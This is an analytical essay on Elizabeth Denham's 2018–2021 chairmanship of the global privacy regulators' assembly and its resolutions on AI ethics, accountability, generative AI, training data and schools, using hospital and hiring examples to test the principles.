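# Elizabeth Denham and the International Privacy Regulators' Declarations on AI Ethics

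## Denham's three years as chair of the privacy commissioners' conference

Elizabeth Denham is a Canadian regulator who headed the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, from 2016 to 2021. Data protection authorities are independent public bodies that supervise how organisations use personal data and enforce the law on it. From October 2018 to October 2021, Denham also chaired their worldwide body, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), which became the Global Privacy Assembly in late 2019. Its members adopted a declaration on the ethics of artificial intelligence on the day they elected her, and during her term they added resolutions on accountability for AI systems and on facial recognition.

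### How the Conference works

The conference first met in Bonn in 1979 at the invitation of the German federal commissioner for data protection (BfDI, *Global Privacy Assembly*). It had more than 120 members by October 2018 (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner elected chair of the International Conference of Data Protection*, 2018) and has over 130 today.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2020), the consolidated text that applied in the last year of Denham's term, sets out the conditions for membership. A member must be a public body with a basis in law, and its main tasks must include supervising data protection or privacy law. That law must be compatible with the principal international instruments, and the body must have adequate powers and real independence. Public bodies that do not meet these conditions can attend as observers, as can international organisations.

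Members meet once a year. They elect the chair, admit newcomers and vote on texts in a closed session for members and observers only. The host authority may add an open session for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The open session in Brussels in 2018 had an audience of over 1,400.

A member or working group drafts a resolution and finds at least four co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions where possible. The draft must normally reach the chair eight weeks before the closed session so that other members can propose amendments. The sponsors then answer questions, and the members vote. Members aim for consensus, but if they cannot reach it, a majority of the votes cast decides. Abstentions do not count, and each country has one vote however many authorities it sends. Difficult proposals may be discussed separately first. In October 2020, for example, members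 discussed a plan for joint statements before the session at which the draft came up for adoption (Global Privacy Assembly, 2021).

The Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Assembly has no legal status, and its members saw "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it any. It cannot penalise an authority that votes for a text and then ignores it, and it has no power over companies or governments, whose duties come from national law. Any influence a resolution has must come from what individual authorities do with it in their own jurisdictions. Under the rules, sponsors provide a contact person for a year, and members are only "encouraged" to tell the secretariat about any action they take.

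The chair has little formal power. She convenes and chairs the Executive Committee, which has five elected members plus the previous and next hosts, and she co-chairs the closed session with the host authority. She may also represent the Assembly abroad. But the committee decides by consensus or majority, and the chair has no casting vote. She cannot adopt a resolution, admit a member or change the rules. She also cannot speak for the members between meetings without asking them. Under a procedure from October 2020, members have 14 days to opt out of a proposed statement, and it cannot be issued in the Assembly's name if more than a tenth opt out or abstain.

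Her practical influence came from administrative work. The conference did not yet have a permanent secretariat, so the chair's own office had to supply one, and ICO staff kept the files and ran the consultations. An office in that position can shape much of what reaches a vote, even though it doesn't decide any of it. In its first annual report under Denham, the ICDPPC (2019) thanked the ICO's communications team, among others, for this administrative work and credited the secretariat with new procedures for handling resolutions and choosing hosts.

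### From annual meeting to permanent body

Denham was elected chair on 23 October 2018, at the end of a closed session that had already set much of her programme. Members had adopted the AI declaration and a roadmap resolution. The resolution called for a permanent network in place of a yearly gathering, and for a multi-year policy strategy. Her committee drafted that strategy at a workshop in London in March 2019 and put it out for consultation.

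Members approved the strategy in Tirana, Albania, that October. It had three "pillars": common global standards, cooperation in enforcement, and a list of policy themes. In *Opening remarks from 41st ICDPPC Open Session*, Denham (2019) called the outcome "an historic agreement". At the same meeting, members confirmed her as chair for two more years. They also chose the new name and agreed to set up a reference panel of outsiders in 2020, as reported in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO continues to invest in international cooperation*. The panel has existed since 2021, a year later than planned, and has 15 experts, according to the University of Ottawa's *Teresa Scassa to help shape the future of global privacy*.

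The pandemic was the Assembly's first test as a year-round body. In May 2020 it created a COVID-19 taskforce, which ran webinars and collected material for authorities whose governments wanted advice on contact-tracing apps and health data. Opening the online closed session that October, Denham (2020) credited Raymund Liboro of the Philippines, who led the taskforce, and the Hong Kong commissioner's team, which compiled a compendium of good practice. She also said the Assembly had brought Google and Apple into its discussions about the privacy design of their software interface.

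She left the chair in October 2021, after what the Global Privacy Assembly described as a completed three-year term, and the members elected Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena of Mexico's authority, INAI, to succeed her. At her last meeting as chair, they also adopted a plan for the next two years, the Assembly's *Adopted resolution on the Assembly's Strategic Direction (2021-23)* (2021). The ICO sponsored the resolution, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. Her reforms generally followed this process, with her office drafting proposals and canvassing for support, and the members making the decisions.

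Parts of the roadmap took far longer than Denham's term. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution to amend the road map and the timeline* (2023), which the ICO again co-sponsored, amended the timetable five years after members had ordered the necessary rule changes. At Denham's last meeting, members recognised the need for a funded secretariat. The Executive Committee later chose the Philippine authority to run the first one funded by members' fees, according to Manila Bulletin's *NPC to serve as secretariat at Global Privacy Assembly*. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules Procedures* (2024) separated the chair's role from the secretariat's, so later chairs have less administrative machinery than Denham had.

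The Assembly asks its members to be independent, but its chair holds office as the head or delegate of a national authority, which a national legislature can abolish. No internal reform could remove this weakness. A constitutional reform in Mexico then exposed it by dissolving INAI while its commissioner, Josefina Román Vergara, was chairing the Assembly. The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA elects Bulgarian Commission as Interim Chair* records that the Executive Committee elected the Bulgarian commission, represented by Ventsislav Karadjov, as interim chair on 17 December 2024.

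The present chair is Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Members elected him in Seoul in September 2025 for two years, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada elected to lead international forum of data protection* (2025). In the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter June* (2026), he reported a new subcommittee to audit the membership fees, the first of its kind. The latest annual meeting took place in Brussels in November 2026. Its resolutions, listed in *AI and Education* by the French authority CNIL, covered AI in schools and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

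### What Denham argued for

On accepting the chair, Denham said she wanted to lead "a decade of global data protection", in which privacy would become an ordinary part of designing digital products. At the open session in Brussels the next day, she argued that regulators had a say in digital ethics but that companies had duties too, and should carry out ethics assessments, set up consumer committees or appoint an independent expert. Agence Europe's *Time has come to have a code of ethics for digital world* paraphrased these remarks, so it is uncertain how strongly she made the demand. The steps would in any case have been voluntary, since the chair could not require them.

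In her last opening remarks as chair, which the Global Privacy Assembly published in October 2021, Denham gave her plainest statement of what a data protection authority should ask about new technology. When someone sees a chance to improve health care with AI, she said, the regulator should ask whether the system treats people's information fairly. When someone wants to use facial recognition for security, it should ask whether the use is proportionate. These are familiar principles of data protection law applied to new cases, and she offered no test for deciding when a system fails them. She was more worried about regulators' standing, and said they have a seat at the table only "for as long as we earn it".

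Denham became less optimistic over the three years about whether the world's privacy laws were converging. Speaking in New Zealand a few weeks after her election, she saw "a race to the top" led by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Denham, 2018, *International Privacy Forum*). By October 2021 she was telling the Assembly that progress was too slow and that "fresh thinking" was needed.

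### The "Bretton Woods for data"

Denham proposed a conference on personal data similar in ambition to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where 730 delegates from almost 50 countries planned the post-war financial order, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. She had first aired the idea that May, in a speech published by the ICO, and developed it in September at an Oxford Internet Institute event.

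Denham argued that personal data can travel around the world moments after someone opens an app, while the legal checks on it remain domestic. She saw several problems with this. Regulators find it hard to act together against a multinational company or after an international breach because their legal systems differ. Businesses follow several sets of rules to reach one set of customers, and people do not know where to turn for help. Governments, meanwhile, decide whether data may leave by assessing one another's laws country by country. The EU calls a favourable result an "adequacy" decision.

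She then claimed that the laws already overlapped enough to build on. An Assembly working group had compared ten international frameworks and found strong similarities in their core principles, in the rights they give individuals and in the requirement for an independent supervisor. But she said the frameworks lacked a connection, and that existing transfer schemes were "a series of bridges, rather than a single railroad". She proposed that governments, together with bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization, convene a conference, which might produce a global accord. In the Oxford speech, quoted at length in Decision Marketing's *Denham*, she explained that countries would qualify by showing a commitment to data protection backed by independent regulation. Members could then send low-risk data to one another.

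The argument is weakest where it moves from shared principles to shared trust. Two countries' laws can both require fairness while one regulator enforces the requirement and the other lacks the staff or courage to do so, and neither law necessarily shows much about what data the police may read. Denham knew this, and in the same Oxford speech she pointed out that people in countries with a history of secret police may distrust police access to data, and that Europe treats privacy as a human right while North America has tended to treat it as a consumer right.

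Denham said an accord need not remove cultural differences. Earlier talk of convergence, she said, had too often meant asking other countries to adopt one's own law. She wanted "a meeting in the middle", with different laws working side by side. This answers the charge of legal imperialism reasonably well, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears that the middle is lower than Europe's current standard. She conceded that an accord "wouldn't be at the level" of the GDPR in *Denham discusses potential for global privacy standard* (2021), a note from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Global Data Review's *Denham* likewise described a framework with lower requirements than GDPR adequacy.

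Her safeguard was to restrict free transfers to low-risk data, but in her October speech she did not say which data would count as low-risk. According to DataEthics' *ICO*, she also argued that the GDPR did not have to be the standard, since the EU already recognised countries such as Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Those recognitions are a shaky precedent, because the EU granted them after judging each country's law against its own.

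Earlier attempts had also met obstacles, which Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who moderated a panel at the Tirana meeting, listed in 2019. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme of the Asia-Pacific economies, had two countries fully involved after seven years. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty had attracted eight parties from outside Europe, but he questioned how many of them could ratify its stricter new version. Privacy Laws & Business' *Changes in the regulation of international transfers of personal data* reports his later argument that the existing system of country-by-country recognition becomes unmanageable once 130 countries have export rules. Denham saw the problem in a similar way, though Greenleaf had good reason to doubt her solution.

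No such accord has followed, and Denham soon stopped expecting one. By March 2023 she was an adviser at the law firm Baker McKenzie. IAPP's *DPI UK dispatch enforcement data flows and UK reforms on the docket* reports that she told a London conference that month she had made the call "back when I was optimistic". Citing Ukraine, Brexit and China, she now thought an agreement among "the rule-of-law democracies" was the most one could hope for, though not that year. The campaigner Max Schrems, on the same panel, called the complicated restrictions on data transfers a "logical consequence" of having privacy laws at all. In November 2026 the Assembly's open programme still included a session on convergence in "a fragmented regulatory world", according to IAPP's *GPA in Action* (2026).

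### Aims on record, effects off it

The accord is easier to judge than Denham's other reforms, because a treaty would have left a text. Her speeches are good evidence of what she wanted and in what order, and the Assembly's records establish who sponsored a text and when members adopted it. But both kinds of source come from people with an interest in the Assembly's success, and they mostly record activity. The achievements in the ICDPPC's 2019 report include a relaunched newsletter, a finished strategy and better communication between members; the committee met nine times when the rules required two meetings. Participation is also difficult to interpret. The Global Privacy Assembly noted that by 19 June 2019 the committee had 35 responses to its consultation on the strategy, from a membership of more than 120, and that the committee took them as broad support.

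In its 2021 strategic plan, the Global Privacy Assembly claimed that its work with the OECD had "real impact", citing two workshops that brought together governments, companies and regulators. Denham gave a more specific example when she said that the ICO's advice to the British government on its contact-tracing app had drawn on conversations with colleagues in the Assembly. The Assembly could plausibly have influenced a national decision in this way, but Denham was describing her own office's work, and she did not say what the government would have done without the advice.

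Better evidence would have to come from the members, but the Global Privacy Assembly's rules make reporting voluntary. The Assembly's files may therefore not show whether an authority changed its practice because of a resolution or voted for it and did nothing.

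## The 2018 Declaration on AI ethics and the resolutions that extended it

Three authorities wrote the AI declaration that members adopted in Brussels on 23 October 2018: France's CNIL, Italy's Garante and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also lists fourteen co-sponsors, including Denham's ICO. According to the ICDPPC, 236 delegates from 76 countries attended the closed session, when Denham's predecessor, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, was still chair. Denham therefore shares credit for the principles with the heads of sixteen other authorities, and her responsibility as chair covers only the Conference's later work.

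The members had first discussed AI and robotics in Marrakesh in 2016. By 2018 they had more concerns: machine learning was making decisions harder to explain, some training data contained biases that led to unfair treatment, and a few companies were coming to dominate the field. They concluded that privacy law alone would not be enough and that "ethical and human rights considerations" should accompany the development of AI.

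### Six principles, applied to a hospital

The Declaration consists mainly of six principles, each with a list of measures. Some measures restate existing law, and others go beyond it. The existing law is above all the GDPR, which had applied for five months. To see the difference, suppose a hospital wants to train a model on its patients' scans and records to detect cancer.

The declaration's fairness principle is largely about purpose. Organisations should use personal data only in ways compatible with the reason they collected it. This rule, called purpose limitation, is long established in law. The members extended it to AI systems, which should also stay consistent with their original purposes. They went beyond the law by asking organisations to consider effects on groups and on society, and by recognising a need for "boundaries on certain uses", though they did not name any use that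 should be off limits. The hospital collected its records to treat people, and it is unclear whether training a diagnostic model is compatible with that purpose. A patient might accept a model that the hospital uses on its own wards but object to one that it sells. The members gave no test for separating the two cases. They also did not say whether medical research counts as compatible, though the GDPR generally treats it as compatible if there are safeguards.

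Under the principle of vigilance and accountability, the members wanted audits, continuous monitoring and impact assessments (documented studies of the harm a system could do, completed before anyone uses it). They also wanted education and research, shared standards, and demonstrable governance, such as an independent ethics committee. The GDPR already required organisations to show that they comply, and to carry out an impact assessment where the risk to people is high. It did not require ethics committees, and it put no direct duties on software suppliers that never handle the data. The Declaration would make such a supplier share responsibility with a hospital that uses its software, but it is unclear how. If the model misses a tumour, the doctor, the hospital and the supplier can each blame the others. The members raised liability in the preamble but left it out of the principles.

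The law already required organisations to tell people how their data is used. On transparency and intelligibility, the members also wanted people to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and to learn enough about its purpose and effects to allow "overall human control". They favoured research on explainable AI, systems that outsiders can audit, and explanations suited to each audience. For example, a radiologist who uses a model to read scans needs to know when it tends to fail, while a patient may mainly want to know that a model read the scan. A model that is more accurate than the radiologists but that nobody can explain is a difficult case. The members wanted explanations to improve, but did not say whether a hospital may use such a model in the meantime.

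The core of "ethics by design" closely follows Article 25 of the GDPR, with the members asking for technical and organisational safeguards both at the planning stage and during processing. They added that the expected effects on society as well as on individuals should be assessed and documented throughout a project, and that specific requirements should be set for ethical use. The hospital would probably remove names from the records and limit who can see them. But a rare disease and a postcode can be enough to identify someone, and the members set no standard for how anonymous training data should be. They also did not consider whether a trained model could reveal personal data.

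The principle on empowering individuals is mostly existing law. It covers the rights to information, access, objection and erasure "where applicable", and the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine. Where that right does not apply, people should at least be able to challenge the decision, which is a useful fallback in countries without rules like the GDPR's. The members also said that the right to object covers technologies that influence people's opinions or personal development, and they recommended accessible interfaces and more public engagement. If a patient asks the hospital to erase her record after training, the hospital can delete the file, but the record has already helped to shape the model, and the members did not say whether the hospital must retrain it. They also left open how carefully a doctor must check a diagnosis before it stops being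 solely automated, a question they returned to in a 2025 resolution on human oversight.

Finally, the members wanted organisations to reduce unlawful bias. The law already required them to keep data accurate and up to date, and banned many forms of discrimination, so the main additions were research into technical remedies and a promise of more guidance. To find out whether the model misses more cancers in one ethnic group, the hospital needs to know its patients' ethnicity, but this is sensitive information that it should otherwise collect sparingly. The Declaration contains no advice on how to weigh checking for bias against limiting data collection.

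### International governance and the working group

The members did not think they could deal with AI alone. Because its development crosses borders and "may affect all humanity", they called for common international governance principles, which governments, companies and others would work on together. Data protection authorities would take part alongside competition and consumer regulators. The members named no institution to lead the work and set no deadline, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

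In the 2018 declaration, the commissioners set up a permanent working group on ethics and data protection in AI to write guidance on the principles and promote them among governments, standards bodies, companies, researchers and users. The group held its first call in January 2019, three months into Denham's term, but her office had little part in its work. According to the ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019), the EDPS and the French and Hong Kong authorities co-chaired the group, and the EDPS provided the secretariat. The draft work programme lists the ICO only as a possible contributor to a statement on accountability, which became the subject of a resolution in 2020.

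The draft programme had ten actions, including a library of guidelines and a collection of real cases, from school admissions to predictive medicine. The Italian authority was to study whether the wish to eliminate bias was leading developers to collect as much personal data as possible. The members had endorsed attention to society at large in October 2018, but by the following summer some were uneasy about two further papers, on AI's environmental impact and on inequality, because they were unsure how a data protection authority could speak on such matters.

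The working group was still active in 2023 and still took its mandate from the 2018 Declaration, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Ethics and Data Protection in AI Working Group 2023* (2023).

### Industry and civil society respond

Denham's Executive Committee invited public comments on the Declaration until 15 February 2019. The members had already adopted the text, so the comments could only inform the working group's later guidance. Of the seventeen submissions, eight came from businesses and their associations, including Google and the insurers Aviva and AIG, and one came from eight Latin American NGOs acting together. None came from the Asia-Pacific region. The Hong Kong authority, which summarised the submissions, advised its colleagues to bear in mind the dominance of commercial respondents. All the respondents generally supported the principles, which were broad, but disagreed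 about what they should mean in practice.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2019), or CIPL, belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and describes itself as an independent think tank with over 70 member companies. The firm announced in *CIPL submits comments to ICDPPC declaration on ethics and data protection* (2019) that CIPL wanted changes to all six principles. Its proposal on fairness would have had the largest effect. CIPL argued that because developers often find unforeseen beneficial uses for data, the conference's members should welcome reuse, consider its risks and benefits, and accept any use that does not undermine or conflict with the original purpose.

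The hospital's plan would easily pass this test, since training a model doesn't worsen a patient's treatment. Selling the records to an advertiser would arguably pass too. The only obstacle would be the weighing of risks and benefits, which the organisation that wants the data would presumably do itself.

CIPL had a better case on bias, because a developer who cannot see patients' race or sex has trouble checking whether a model works poorly for some of them. It wanted the Declaration to make such data easier to obtain and share. On transparency, CIPL said that nobody can explain why certain complex algorithms reach a specific result, and it proposed human review, complaint procedures and feedback tools as alternatives. It also wanted the members to balance a person's right to have their data deleted against the need to use it in a model.

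Other companies objected to the Declaration's scope. DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to ICDPPC public consultation on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019) complained of a "blanket application" of data protection principles to all AI systems, including those that involve no personal data. The criticism was fair, because the members barely distinguished a model that inspects machine parts, which raises few privacy questions, from one that screens patients. The association, whose corporate members included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also argued that publishing source code would not help people understand a system. But the members had not demanded source code and had already asked that any information be meaningful, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than it seemed.

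The Latin American groups wanted stricter duties. In Al Sur's *Public consultation*, they presented the exercise as an opening for perspectives from the Global South. They argued that it is unfair to expect individuals to inform themselves about such complex systems, and that organisations should therefore respect people's rights whether or not they have obtained consent. They also wanted independent audits of AI in public institutions. They disagreed with Bitkom, a German industry association, which thought effects on groups were too ambiguous for data protection authorities to assess. Their example was software that uses biased databases to predict which parts of a city will have the most crime. The harm from such software falls on a whole district even if no resident's file contains an error.

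Some campaigners doubted that more principles were the right response. At a private round table in Tunis in June 2019, attended by groups including Amnesty International and Access Now, several participants urged the regulators to concentrate on enforcing existing laws.

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a civil society text produced in Brussels on the same day as the Declaration, contains twelve rights, obligations and prohibitions, most of them firmer than anything the members adopted. Under the Declaration, whether a patient could refuse a solely automated diagnosis or only challenge it depended on where she lived. The Guidelines would always give her the right to a final decision by a person, and to know the factors, logic and techniques behind the result. The hospital could use the model only after adequately evaluating its benefits and risks,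 and would have to shut it down if human control became impossible. The members had mentioned boundaries without specifying any, but the Guidelines ban secret profiling and general-purpose scores that a national government gives its citizens.

Such rules are easier to check than the Declaration's but harder to satisfy. If CIPL was right that some models cannot be explained, the right to know a decision's logic would bar hospitals from using those models, even if they found many cancers. CIPL would have accepted human review instead of an explanation, while The Public Voice demanded both.

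Neither camp got the Declaration changed. The Hong Kong authority ended its summary by advising the working group "to note" the comments as it developed guidance, and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* lists no revised version of the 2018 text. The comments may have influenced later resolutions. In 2023, members endorsed the independent audits that the NGOs had wanted and the attention to risk that industry had asked for, but this is weak evidence of influence because both ideas were already common among regulators. CIPL's proposal to ease access to sensitive data appears in neither the 2023 resolution nor the 2025 resolution on training data.

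### Generative AI, training data and schools

Members of the Global Privacy Assembly returned to the principles two years after Denham left the chair, once chatbots and image generators had reached the public. The EDPS sponsored the Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), and the ICO was one of nineteen co-sponsors. The resolution's preamble refers to the "ethics by design" approach of 2018, but its nine principles are mostly the standard headings of data protection law: lawful basis, purpose, minimisation, accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design, individual rights and accountability.

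The detail under those headings is new. Where the members had spoken in 2018 of "all relevant stakeholders", they now addressed developers, providers and deployers. The members said that where the law requires a legal basis, these companies should identify a separate one for each of collecting data, building training and test sets, users' interactions with the system, and the content it generates. The companies should use personal data for training only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment. They should document where their datasets came from and how they filtered them, and repeat the assessment after any major change in what the system can do. The members also asked for protection against attacks that extract personal data from a trained model, a danger they had left out in 2018.

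They also came closer to setting limits, stating that companies should neither build nor operate a generative system that is illegal to use or that has "considerable potential" to lead to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment. Applying this standard still requires judgement, and it is much less definite than the bans in the Universal Guidelines.

The next resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), addressed the hospital's first problem, the reuse of data. Australia's authority sponsored it, and the ICO was not among the fifteen co-sponsors. Under its eight principles, an organisation may use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or the law authorises it. The new use must also fit people's reasonable expectations. The members added that a developer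 does not gain a lawful basis merely because the data is public, and that it should first consider whether it could train the model without personal data.

This is a real improvement for the hospital. It could ask its patients, look for a law that permits the training, or argue for compatibility, though it would still have no test for compatibility. The members said people should be able to request deletion of data used in training, where the law provides for it, but again did not say what should happen to a model already trained on that data.

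The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) describes that year's resolutions as a move from a broad approach to specific issues. The change reduced the attention given to effects on groups and society, the most original part of the 2018 Declaration. The training-data resolution has no principle or listed measure devoted to these effects and is mainly about developers' duties to the individuals whose data they use.

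In November 2026 members applied the same method to a single sector, education. Preparations had begun by March 2025, when the working group on digital education planned a task force on AI, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *DEWG Annual Report 2025* (2025). The resulting resolution has eleven principles, which CNIL set out on 3 December. Many are familiar, such as impact assessments, security and privacy by design. Others are suited to schools in particular, and they put the best interests of the child first, set "strict" purpose limits, and guarantee the rights of children, their guardians and educational professionals. Another principle covers procurement and contracts, which is practical because a school has most influence over a supplier before it signs.

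The resolution also contains six commitments. In one, members stress the need for a legal framework on AI in education. In 2023 and 2025 they had insisted that existing laws already applied to AI, so this looks like an admission that, at least for children, those laws may not be enough. The other five are to raise awareness, encourage guidelines, promote the resolution, work with other organisations and share resources, none of which requires an authority to inspect schools.

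An adopted text is good evidence that regulators agreed on its wording, but not that anyone complied with it. Agreement was broad by 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum found only one abstention in that year's public documents, by the US Federal Trade Commission. The members' own preambles give some reason to doubt compliance. The members had endorsed purpose limitation for AI in 2018. In 2023 they were "concerned" about the indiscriminate collection of personal data from publicly accessible sources, and in 2025 they wrote that such collection, without a proper legal basis, was "imperilling" the right to privacy.

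## The 2020 resolution on AI accountability and the survey behind it

The 2018 Declaration left open who should be held responsible when an AI system does harm. Members of the Global Privacy Assembly took up the question in the *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which they passed at an online closed session in October 2020. Its four main sponsors were the privacy commissioner of Hong Kong, Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, Germany's federal commissioner and the ICO. Thirteen other authorities co-sponsored it, including those of Argentina, the Philippines and Burkina Faso.

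Denham's office therefore had a bigger formal role than in 2018, when it was only a co-sponsor. But the four main sponsors put their names to the whole text, and no passage can be credited to the ICO alone or to Denham personally. The following month, the Hong Kong authority said it wanted to address the risks of organisations collecting too much data and keeping it too long, processing it without enough transparency or consent, re-identifying people without authority, and discriminating against some social groups (PCPD, 2020).

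### Responsibility stays with people

The central claim is that responsibility for the operation and effects of an AI system "remains with human actors", and that both the organisations that develop a system and those that use it are accountable. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software to score 2,000 applicants for 40 vacancies. The software compares applicants with past employees who did well, and it gives a good candidate a low score because she spent three years caring for a parent. In the members' view, the chain cannot blame the software, and the supplier cannot blame the chain for choosing to use it.

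They did not divide the responsibility between the two companies, however. The candidate could still find that each refers her to the other.

The members defined accountability as complying with data protection and privacy rules and being able to demonstrate it. A retail chain that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, must have evidence ready for the regulator and the applicants before anyone complains. How much work this requires depends on the risk to human rights. Software that decides who gets a job would call for more than software that predicts how much milk to order.

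### What 38 regulators thought

The working group on AI surveyed the Assembly's members in May and June 2020 and received 38 replies. The Assembly already had more than 120 members in October 2018, so the response rate was probably below 32%. More than 100 members took part in the October 2020 session, according to the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall, so most participants had not answered the survey.

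If all 38 answered every question, the main percentages correspond to these numbers of authorities:

| Answer | Share | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| We have no law or guidance specific to accountability for AI | 68% | 26 |
| Legislation is the most important step for governments | 68% | 26 |
| Engaging with organisations that handle data is the most important step for regulators | 63% | 24 |
| Organisations are ready to cooperate with an investigation | 79% | 30 |
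| Organisations are ready to be held liable if AI fails | 55% | 21 |
| Organisations are ready to disclose that they use AI | 53% | 20 |
| Organisations are ready to keep records of how they assess, design and use AI | 50% | 19 |

The group proposed fourteen accountability measures. Most respondents rated thirteen of them important or very important, and they saw little difference between what developers and users should do. Only about half, some 19 of 38 authorities, gave that rating to personal liability for directors and officers when a system fails. The gap in support between this measure and the others may have been small, because 20 votes would make a majority and the explanatory note has no separate score for each measure.

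The group also asked what should determine how much accountability an organisation owes. The extent of the system's impact on human rights came first, at 84%. Half the respondents thought the organisation's involvement in the design was relevant, and 44% its technical capability, so a supermarket that pleads ignorance of its own software could expect limited sympathy. (No whole number out of 38 rounds to 44%. Either some members skipped the question or someone rounded down.)

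However, only a minority of respondents thought organisations in their countries were ready for most of the measures. Cooperating with an investigation scored highest for readiness, but it is already a legal duty in many places and takes no technical skill. By implication, fewer than half thought organisations were ready to test a system properly, explain its decisions or let a person intervene. These are the measures the supermarket's candidate needs most.

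The survey results are regulators' opinions. The working group did not question companies or examine their systems, so the 53% figure for disclosure does not mean that 53% of companies were ready to disclose anything. Regulators also tend to meet companies through complaints, investigations and requests for advice, and those companies may be unusually careless or careful.

Members also chose whether to reply. Those already working on AI may have been more likely to answer, or those with no rules may have been keener to ask for help. Even the figure for national rules, which a regulator ought to know exactly, cannot be extended to the whole membership. With 120 members, the share without such rules could have ranged from 22%, if every authority that did not reply had them, to 90%, if none did.

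### Twelve measures and a job application

Two of the resolution's twelve measures apply before an AI system is used. The supermarket chain would assess how the software could affect human rights, including privacy, and would test its accuracy, reliability, security and bias. Testing for bias matters because the software learns from data on past employees. If the chain's managers rarely promoted people with career gaps, the software may give such people lower scores even though nobody programmed it to.

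Three more measures cover records and disclosure. The chain would document the system from design to use, disclose the results of its impact assessment, and reveal that it uses AI, what data the AI uses, and the logic behind it. Because the chain bought the software, it would depend on the supplier for much of this. The members addressed both companies but did not ask the supplier to share its records.

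The chain would identify a person who could hear the candidate's concerns and have the decision re-examined. It would also explain the decision in clear language and have a human intervene, both "upon request". But a rejected candidate who is told only that other applicants were stronger has little reason to request anything. Her recourse therefore depends heavily on the chain having told her about the software.

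The last four of the twelve measures concern monitoring and audit. People at the chain would keep checking the software's performance and correct problems promptly, and staff would have a channel for reporting breaches or serious risks. The chain would also keep the system auditable and be ready to demonstrate accountability to the regulator. Finally, it would discuss wider social and economic effects with NGOs, public authorities and academics. This last measure covers a harm the others could miss. If every large employer in a town buys the same software, a person with a career gap may be unable to find work anywhere, and no single employer's assessment would reveal it.

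### What changed between the survey and the resolution

The survey had asked about assessing "ethical" impact, but the resolution changed this to impact on human rights. The new standard is easier to apply because treaties and court decisions define rights in some detail, whereas ethics committees may never agree on what is ethical. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US civil society group, welcomed the resolution as significant and highlighted the human rights assessment.

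The members dropped liability for organisations from the list, although most respondents had thought it important. The omission is defensible because legislatures and courts impose liability, and a company cannot adopt it as it would a testing procedure. The members could still have asked governments to impose it, but instead asked them in general terms to clarify "legal obligations regarding accountability". They also dropped directors' liability, which had been the least popular proposal.

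Certification moved from the measures to a request that governments, standards bodies, companies and others work with regulators on ways to demonstrate compliance. This was sensible because the standards for a certificate had not yet been written.

Two smaller changes affect the candidate more directly. The survey referred to explanations "by human beings", but the resolution requires only that they be clear and understandable, so the chain could send her one written by a machine. The resolution also replaced human oversight of automated decisions, a separate measure in the survey, with the contact person and intervention on request. However, the members added bias testing and disclosure of the data and logic behind a system.

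The most important change was in the verb, as the members urged organisations only "to consider implementing" the twelve measures. A company could do that and still adopt none of them. In the next clause, the members more firmly urged organisations to implement measures appropriate to the risk to human rights, but they left each organisation to judge what is appropriate. Governments, too, have only to "consider the need" for new legislation, though 26 of the 38 respondents had put legislation first.

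### Was the resolution too weak?

The case for mild wording is that the members work under very different laws. An authority in a country with no rules on automated decisions cannot require companies to explain them, and it might have opposed a text that did. A broad text also helps commissioners who want better laws at home, because they can show that colleagues abroad want them too. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2020), for example, linked the new resolutions to the main theme of Commissioner Daniel Therrien's latest report to Parliament, the need for legal frameworks that protect privacy while allowing useful technology.

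This defence works for liability and certification, where countries' laws differ most, but less well for the word "consider". The resolution was not binding, so firmer wording would not have forced any authority to act beyond its powers. The members could have asked for a few basic measures and left the rest optional. Disclosing the use of AI was an obvious choice, since a majority of respondents thought it important and 20 of the 38 thought organisations were ready for it. A regulator could then have cited a minimum that its counterparts had agreed on, whereas under the adopted wording a company could reply that it had considered the matter.

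Some legislatures and regulators have since made similar measures compulsory. Kyoungsic Min's *The ADM moment* (2026) describes two sets of rules on automated decision-making. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to give notice before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and to explain the outcome.

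In California, the supermarket's candidate would therefore have enforceable versions of several measures that the members had only asked companies to consider. Australia's authority co-sponsored the 2020 resolution, but that is weak evidence that the resolution caused the change. European law already contained related rights in 2018, and lawmakers could have borrowed from it.

### When human oversight is meaningful

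By 2025 many employers could say that a person approved every decision their software made. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) addressed whether that approval meant anything. Canada's authority submitted it for the working group on AI, with thirteen co-sponsors that included Hong Kong but not the ICO.

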